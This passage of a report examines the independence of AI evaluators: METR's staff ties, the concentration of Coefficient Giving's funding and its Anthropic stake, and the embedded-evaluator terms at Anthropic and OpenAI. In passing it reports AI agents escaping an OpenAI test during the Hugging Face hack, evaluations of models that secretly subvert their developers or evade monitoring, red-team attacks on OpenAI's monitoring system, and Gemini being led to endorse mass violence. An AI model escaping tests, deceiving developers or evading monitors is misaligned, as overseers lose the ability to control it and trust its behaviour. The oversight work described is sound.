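METR's independence became a wider public issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work permanently inside AI companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics of METR's ties to the industry. Gyges gave the most detailed criticism a few days after Amodei's proposal. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and Gyges considered the comparison so misleading that it amounted to sabotage of real oversight.

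METR has disclosed that its staff have personal ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Someone who had lived with or dated the people under review would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and so might someone whose boss had done so.

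Career ties add to the problem. Xataka names Joe Benton, who had just joined METR from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. METR responds that it has to follow safety research closely enough to judge companies' increasingly complex arguments, which means hiring people who might otherwise work at those companies. That is a good reason to hire them, but a weaker one for letting a former Anthropic employee assess Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Benton has done so.

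Gyges thinks that METR's staff of about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, couldn't even record what goes on at a company with thousands of employees. This is hard to dispute if the job is continuous supervision. Reviewing a company's written argument takes far fewer people, and METR found serious faults in one of Anthropic's written arguments that way. But a reviewer, unlike a supervisor, can't see the company's practices directly and has to rely on it to describe them honestly. The $71 million can pay for supervision only if METR finds people to hire.

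METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. He doubts METR would ever resell them, but he counts them as payment. Access to models is also valuable to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

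METR could use donations to buy tokens for public models, but not access to unreleased ones. Its disclosures should therefore list free tokens separately from access to unreleased models, and estimate what the tokens would have cost.

Gyges also questions the donations. He reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and he points to Coefficient Giving's own ties to Anthropic. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it. If the $71 million includes this grant, the grant would make up about 14% of the total, which is a significant share but not enough to control METR.

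Gyges ranks companies' power to withdraw access last among the objections, but it may be the most serious. Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, and METR's staff know that. METR has still published critical reports, so the threat has not silenced it. But outsiders can't tell whether METR has softened a sentence or left a question unasked, since that would leave no public trace. The AI Security Institute has the same weakness, so the problem comes from the lack of a legal right to access and has little to do with who pays.

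According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said after early trials with GPT-4 and Claude that it had not audited either model and did not intend to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It said its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation for whoever did the auditing. Gyges criticises METR for not correcting Amodei when he attributed a much larger role to it.

### What disclosure can fix

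METR's main reply to such criticism is its conflict-of-interest policy, in which it commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. Staff must write down every potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They must then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (policy quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

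This test is demanding because it depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, regardless of anyone's good intentions. METR can use it to identify a reviewer whose partner works at Anthropic and move that reviewer to another project. But METR's own staff have to judge what the outsider would think, and people tend to see their own friendships as harmless.

Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the evaluators' network, applies METR's test to the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the AI developers were oil companies. His comparison is a fair warning about appearances, but it doesn't show that these ties have changed any evaluator's findings. METR's May review of Anthropic is evidence that such ties don't always lead to a favourable report.

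METR can't answer this structural objection by reassigning one employee. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could afford that, and the firm wouldn't share an office or a social circle with the people whose ties it was judging.

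## Coefficient Giving and the concentration of donors

METR can refuse money from AI companies because enough donors are willing to pay for its work. For many other evaluators and research groups, the largest donors are a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Their foundation, Good Ventures, relies on grant recommendations from Coefficient Giving, a legally separate organisation. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and it now advises other donors too.

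### From recommendation to grant

Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, without waiting for applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A grant investigator on its staff studies an organisation and recommends an amount. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, as Coefficient Giving explains in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

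Coefficient Giving also encourages the groups it funds to ask for more, and helps start organisations it thinks should exist. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is larger than the institute's annual budget.

Fast decisions help an evaluator that needs to hire people before the next model is released. They also leave fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a mistake by a donor this large affects much of the field. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, grants for AI governance typically last one or two years, so recipients soon have to think about renewal.

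### How much of the money comes from one source

Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about a hundred times the annual appropriation of the US government's institute.

Its share of the total is harder to pin down, because no one keeps complete accounts for the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives estimates for each of the main donors:

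| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funders with an estimate | $19 million | $30 million |
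| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

Replacing the estimate of $400 million with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million lowers the 2025 share only slightly, to about 70%. But the two figures may not cover the same work, since Coefficient Giving's may leave out policy grants. The Bulletin's estimate comes from 226 published grants and omits any that Coefficient Giving kept private. The Bulletin describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money is counted twice because Coefficient Giving funds other funders in the table.

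*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article critical of the arrangement, puts Coefficient Giving's share much lower, at 30–40% of all tracked AI safety funding, or about $336 million since 2017. The dollar figure matches a third-party tally for 2017 to 2024 recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. That total is out of date, because Coefficient Giving committed more than that in 2025 alone.

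So one organisation probably directed well over half of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. Its share of all AI safety spending was lower, since governments and companies fund a lot of the work. The concentration is consistent with the ICML finding that a few funders support many of the evaluators in system cards. It may be easing, partly because the OpenAI Foundation is becoming a major donor, but that foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

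### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Critics worry more about Coefficient Giving's links to Anthropic than about its size. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job had directly influenced any grant. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes making the same move in November 2025, after almost seven years at the grantmaker.

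Tuna and Moskovitz also have a financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Tuna said they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI.

The stake may now be worth much more. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a later Forbes estimate that it could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic. That would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Good Ventures reported about $10 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing, though it is unclear whether that includes the Anthropic shares. Moskovitz says the couple gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. That answers the charge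 of personal greed, but a foundation with shares in Anthropic can still give away more money when Anthropic does well.

Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give far more than Tuna and Moskovitz. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledged share was worth about $37.8 billion in early 2026. By November, when the company went public, its value had reached $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare, but if the founders gave 1% of it to AI safety in a year, they would match what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

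*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme, and that the company added three dollars for every dollar some early hires gave. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have signed a pledge to give away 10%. Many staff can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock market debut.

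Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky led the work on the policy's February 2026 version. Transformer quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews. A nonprofit that depended on those donations but owned no Anthropic shares could still technically meet the requirement. METR bans gifts from AI company employees, which prevents this in its case, but other evaluators would need a similar rule.

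### Influence without instructions

In a hypothetical case, the largest foundation funding the evaluator Northfield holds billions of dollars in a developer's shares. No one at the foundation ever comments on a report.

Northfield can afford one more project this year. It could test whether the developer's monitors catch misbehaving AI agents or investigate whether the developer should have delayed its latest release. Its grant comes up for renewal in eight months, and several people at the foundation have friends at the developer. The director picks the monitoring project. It is useful, the results will be accurate, and she could defend the choice to anyone. Northfield doesn't investigate the release, and outsiders never learn that it considered doing so.

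A donor can also shape a field by choosing whom to fund. People tend to trust the judgement of those who agree with them. A foundation that wants developers to keep building with better safeguards will probably support groups that improve safeguards and turn down groups that want to stop development. The field as a whole will then lean toward the foundation's view, even if every evaluator it funds reports its own beliefs honestly.

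Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant's complaint is weak evidence, since any grantmaker turns down most applicants. But a refusal matters more when funding is concentrated. If there were ten donors of similar size, a group that one of them disliked could try the other nine. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project that Coefficient Giving declined to fund, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

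The same article describes a real evaluator, SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in the ratings, which looks bad, but SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so an investor's money clearly hasn't prevented criticism. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic ranks first on merit, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy that might help them decide.

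Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged in a widely read post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares paid for METR, and that METR then gave Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos reported the claim without checking it, but also published a reply from Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Bass's claim about favourable reviews fits badly with METR's critical review of Anthropic in May.

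Coefficient Giving has also given $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Tarbell says that donors don't control its reporting, and Transformer discloses the funding in its articles. Still, readers who want an independent account of Coefficient Giving will find that some of the best-informed reporters depend on its funding.

### Safeguards and the case for more funders

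Coefficient Giving's main safeguard is its *Conflict of Interest Policy* for staff, which requires grant investigators to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each conflict, and may tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Staff also can't trade in companies on a restricted list.

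These rules would cover an investigator whose partner works at an evaluator applying for a grant. The public summary has no rule about the donors' own holdings, which create the largest financial conflict. Tuna and Moskovitz could reduce it by selling the Anthropic shares, or by publishing the size of the holding and the name of the nonprofit that has it. Coefficient Giving has taken one related step, announced in Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Gains from those investments would pay for mosquito nets, though it is unclear whether the investments include any frontier developer.

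Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It admits that Coefficient Giving was slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and credits a smaller fund with supporting that work earlier.

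It also gives practical reasons. Good Ventures declines some projects, such as certain conservative policy groups. A European policy group is more convincing when it has European donors. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. An evaluator that caps Good Ventures at half its budget can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures only after raising $1 million elsewhere, so each outside dollar lets its budget grow by two dollars.

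New donors don't necessarily decide independently what to fund. Coefficient Giving's partnerships team advises more than 20 individual donors and invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to get in touch. If those donors follow its recommendations, an evaluator could report a dozen funders even though the same few people recommended it to all of them. Coefficient Giving also refers donors to independent advisers, including Longview Philanthropy.

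The donors with the most new money also have the clearest conflicts of interest. Funding from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation would make AI safety less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but more dependent on people and organizations with large stakes in AI companies. An evaluator is probably safer with one large donor who has a small stake in a developer than with five whose fortunes all come from that developer. Donors whose money has no connection to AI would be better still, but they have given little so far.

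### When the money disappears

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund, part of FTX's charitable arm, had promised grants to many groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Some groups never received the money, and others faced demands to return grants they had already received. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year. That is about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy committed to the field two years later.

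Gifts of Anthropic shares carry less of that risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that grants from legitimately earned shares wouldn't be clawed back even if the industry collapsed. But money promised and not yet paid could still be lost. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to such a loss. A commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

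Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies. If that value fell, evaluators would lose funding just when companies running out of money had strong reasons to cut corners on safety. Another of Chen's commenters was less worried, suggesting that safety funding would matter much less if AI had stalled.

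Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face hack alongside METR, must have started 2024 with enough money for three years at that year's rate of spending, although its accounts are often used as a second warning. Its reported revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, which looks as if a donor stopped giving. But it spent only $2.92 million in 2024 and ended the year with $6.56 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, so it must have started the year with about $9.4 million.

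The timing of grants could explain all of this. American nonprofits often record a grant as revenue when the donor commits to it, even if the money is meant for several years of work, so one large grant can raise revenue in one year and leave almost none for the next. The filing doesn't name Redwood's donors, so a deliberate cut can't be ruled out. Either way, $22,060 is a poor measure of Redwood's financial health in 2024, because it was spending money it already had.

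Redwood's 2026 funding is better evidence of dependence. That year, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. This is about $35 million a year, 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. (Stan reported a grant of $36 million, which may be one year's share.) Redwood can now hire many more researchers, but if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it in 2028, few other donors in the field could replace the money.

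### Philanthropy and public bodies

Donors influence public testing as well as private evaluators. In 2023, Congress asked about the possible role of RAND, a think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, in the US institute's grants. Coefficient Giving lists RAND among the think tanks it has supported to study controls built into AI chips and ways to prevent model theft. Critics feared a loop in which a donor pays a think tank to develop a research agenda, the think tank advises the government, and the government then pays it to carry out the agenda.

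RAND's supporters could answer that it had advised the US government on weapons and security for decades, and that a new institute with few specialists had to get help somewhere. Those are good reasons to consult RAND, but weaker reasons to give it money without an open competition, which would have let other researchers challenge its ideas and its price.

Donors have also paid for policy fellows, specialists who work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies while a nonprofit covers their pay. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service's programme, for example. A lawmaker drafting an AI bill might rely on an adviser whose salary comes from a donor with strong views on AI. But the fellow works for the lawmaker, who can ignore the advice, and without the fellow the office might have nobody who understands the subject. Publishing who pays each fellow would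 let others judge the advice.

Some of this influence comes from funding the tests themselves. Open Philanthropy supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Both are now used to test models before release, and Coefficient Giving says their users include national safety institutes. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a formal partnership with Open Philanthropy.

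Founders Pledge, a smaller donor, is a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, and it has targeted the gaps in regulators' capacity. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five of its grants, worth just over $1.1 million. Founders Pledge argues that the American and British institutes and the EU's AI Office all need outside experts just to carry out their basic duties.

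- FAR.AI received $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for a consortium working with the AI Office.
- Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month project on manipulation, also for the AI Office.
- The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. CAISI already uses its format for recording results.
- Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.
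- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and media work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions.

FAR.AI's earlier work shows what such funding can achieve. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse such violence when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

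The first two grants also show how a donor could steer a regulator by choosing which tests to fund. An office with good tests for manipulation and poor ones for, say, discrimination will find it easier to enforce the rules on manipulation. In this case the AI Office seems to have wanted the work, since the grants supported projects it was already involved in, which makes the charge of private influence much weaker. A public list of donor-funded tests, with the regulator's reasons for choosing each subject, would make it easier to check for such influence.

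The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is harder to defend as technical help. It funds a campaign to win public support for keeping the AI Security Institute, which is a political aim, even if a reasonable one. The institute didn't receive the money, but it benefits if the campaign works. That gives people who already doubt the institute's neutrality another reason to say that private donors are protecting it.

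## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: what the contracts allow

Evaluators whose staff are paid by donors still need a developer's permission to watch a model in training. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to take embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR has agreements with both companies and takes payment from neither, so any difference in what it may see or publish at each company comes from the agreements rather than its funding.

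### Why evaluators wanted access during training

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those tests covered subjects including hacking, deception and laboratory planning. But a test just before release shows only how a nearly finished model behaves. METR argued in January 2025 that such testing was inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it.

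The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was a danger of that kind, because the agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in September that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for the same access as employees.

Apollo Research also argues that developers would benefit from outside evaluation. If OpenAI wanted to show that it never rewarded a model for deceiving people, the proof would be in training records that its competitors would want to see. An outside evaluator could read those records and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders could, but thinks a specialist working with several developers can build expertise that none of them has much reason to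 build alone. Apollo would benefit if this kind of work became normal, though METR, which charges nothing, wants much the same access.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, a two-day visit would have left the investigators with incomplete transcripts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research first planned two days at OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results one of the researchers described as often wrong or missing key details.

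METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone from OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and that their OpenAI devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

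### Two pledges and the White House Accord

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

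Evaluators responded with a public letter setting out their minimum conditions, including control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI.

Then the White House adopted part of the idea. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checks:

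1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

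The Accord allows that these steps might later become law, but for now it leaves nearly everything about the third layer to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't name a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The four layers don't mention payment or publication. A company could hire a friendly firm for a narrow task, send the report to its board committee and plausibly claim to have kept its word.

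### The fight over publication

The details that the Accord left open soon caused trouble. On 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, one of those people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at another company at the same time. The fear is reasonable, because people in this field change jobs often. Both companies are also worth far more than when outside testing began, so a leak would cost them more.

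Trade secrets are often the evidence an investigator needs. The method of rewarding a model during training may be a developer's most valuable technique, and it is also where an investigator would look to find out why the model lies. A rule that protects every trade secret could therefore prevent a report from explaining its findings.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. The terms of its summer exercise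 with METR and Redwood had been stricter.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks continued, OpenAI fired the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that agreements with outside assessors were nearly ready.

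The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, with nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

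Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to share documents could break a rule on sharing them while doing that job, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly against a persistent critic. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts.

The effect on other employees depends less on which version is right. Anyone at OpenAI who knows something awkward has now read that a colleague was told he lost his job over conversations with an evaluator. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni wrote publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. That account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the fear is easy to believe. If staff are too frightened to answer questions, evaluators will learn little from interviewing them, even when an agreement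 allows it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic published its terms. It is creating three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge that | None named |
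| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

There is a sensible case for starting small, since neither side knows yet whether the other will protect secrets or deal fairly. But starting small also means that an evaluator has to satisfy the company to earn the right to publish. SecureBio is reviewing a company that must approve the text and will then decide whether to promote SecureBio. It would face that pressure even if a foundation paid for all the work.

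METR's position is much stronger. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

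Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Reports differ on how the limits apply to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design). Reuters reports that METR can't see them at all, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic can ask METR to remove. The difference matters because METR can only object to the removal of something it has seen.

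Even so, the right to dispute a redaction goes further than the disclosure allowed in METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, each for a specific piece of work. Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the main terms from OpenAI and Apollo.

**Apollo Research** will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the training claim and one on the other three.

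**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR chooses what to investigate in that run, within the access OpenAI agrees to give. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.

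**Goodfire** makes software for studying what happens inside a model. It will help monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an independent check, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

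Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend during training. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can ask OpenAI to confirm it or check the records for a gap that weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report.

The rule has some merit, because the engineer may have misremembered and a company is likely to be more careful about a formal statement than about lunchtime conversation. But OpenAI also controls the records that Apollo would need to check the story. According to Mother Jones, it can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". If OpenAI neither confirmed the story nor supplied the records, readers would learn only that Apollo had asked about something.

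The conversation might not happen, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. So an unapproved engineer who wants to report the lost weekend has to let her employer know, only weeks after the dismissals. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages either, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

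OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

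Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to abandon it quietly. Mowshowitz called the evaluators good and the work valuable, but he agreed that these terms don't amount to employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise. This is convenient for OpenAI, because its agreements probably satisfy the Accord, which is much less demanding than the promise.

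### METR's terms side by side

The comparison below relies on announcements and press reports, because neither company appears to have published its contract with METR.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| METR staff | Six | Not stated |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, risks, incidents and safety practices | One large training run; a test of monitoring agreed in principle |
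| What METR can see | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's risk teams | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only as agreed for the assessment |
| Company veto over findings | None | None announced; OpenAI says it does not approve full reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information |
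| METR's right to respond | Can publicly dispute a redaction | Can disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice |

The two arrangements differ most in what METR can investigate. If METR's staff at Anthropic read something worrying about a project they had never heard of, they can probably follow it up. At OpenAI, a problem in a different training run would be outside METR's assignment, even if it were more serious. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. That proposal called for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. METR had also asked developers to let it interview staff privately.

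History might explain some of these differences, though money can't. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, but its longest stay at OpenAI was three weeks that summer. OpenAI was also in more legal trouble. California sued it the same week as the announcement, and the attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers defending that case would have good reason to worry about what evaluators might write down.

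Anthropic's written terms are better, but they are new, and METR has not yet used them to publish anything that Anthropic strongly wanted to keep private.

### Evaluators that a company can drop

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs an evaluation company, told Reuters that access gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. In her view, evaluators know that their access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

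METR and Redwood have provided some evidence for this. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They also disclosed that, when drafting, editing and redacting it, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

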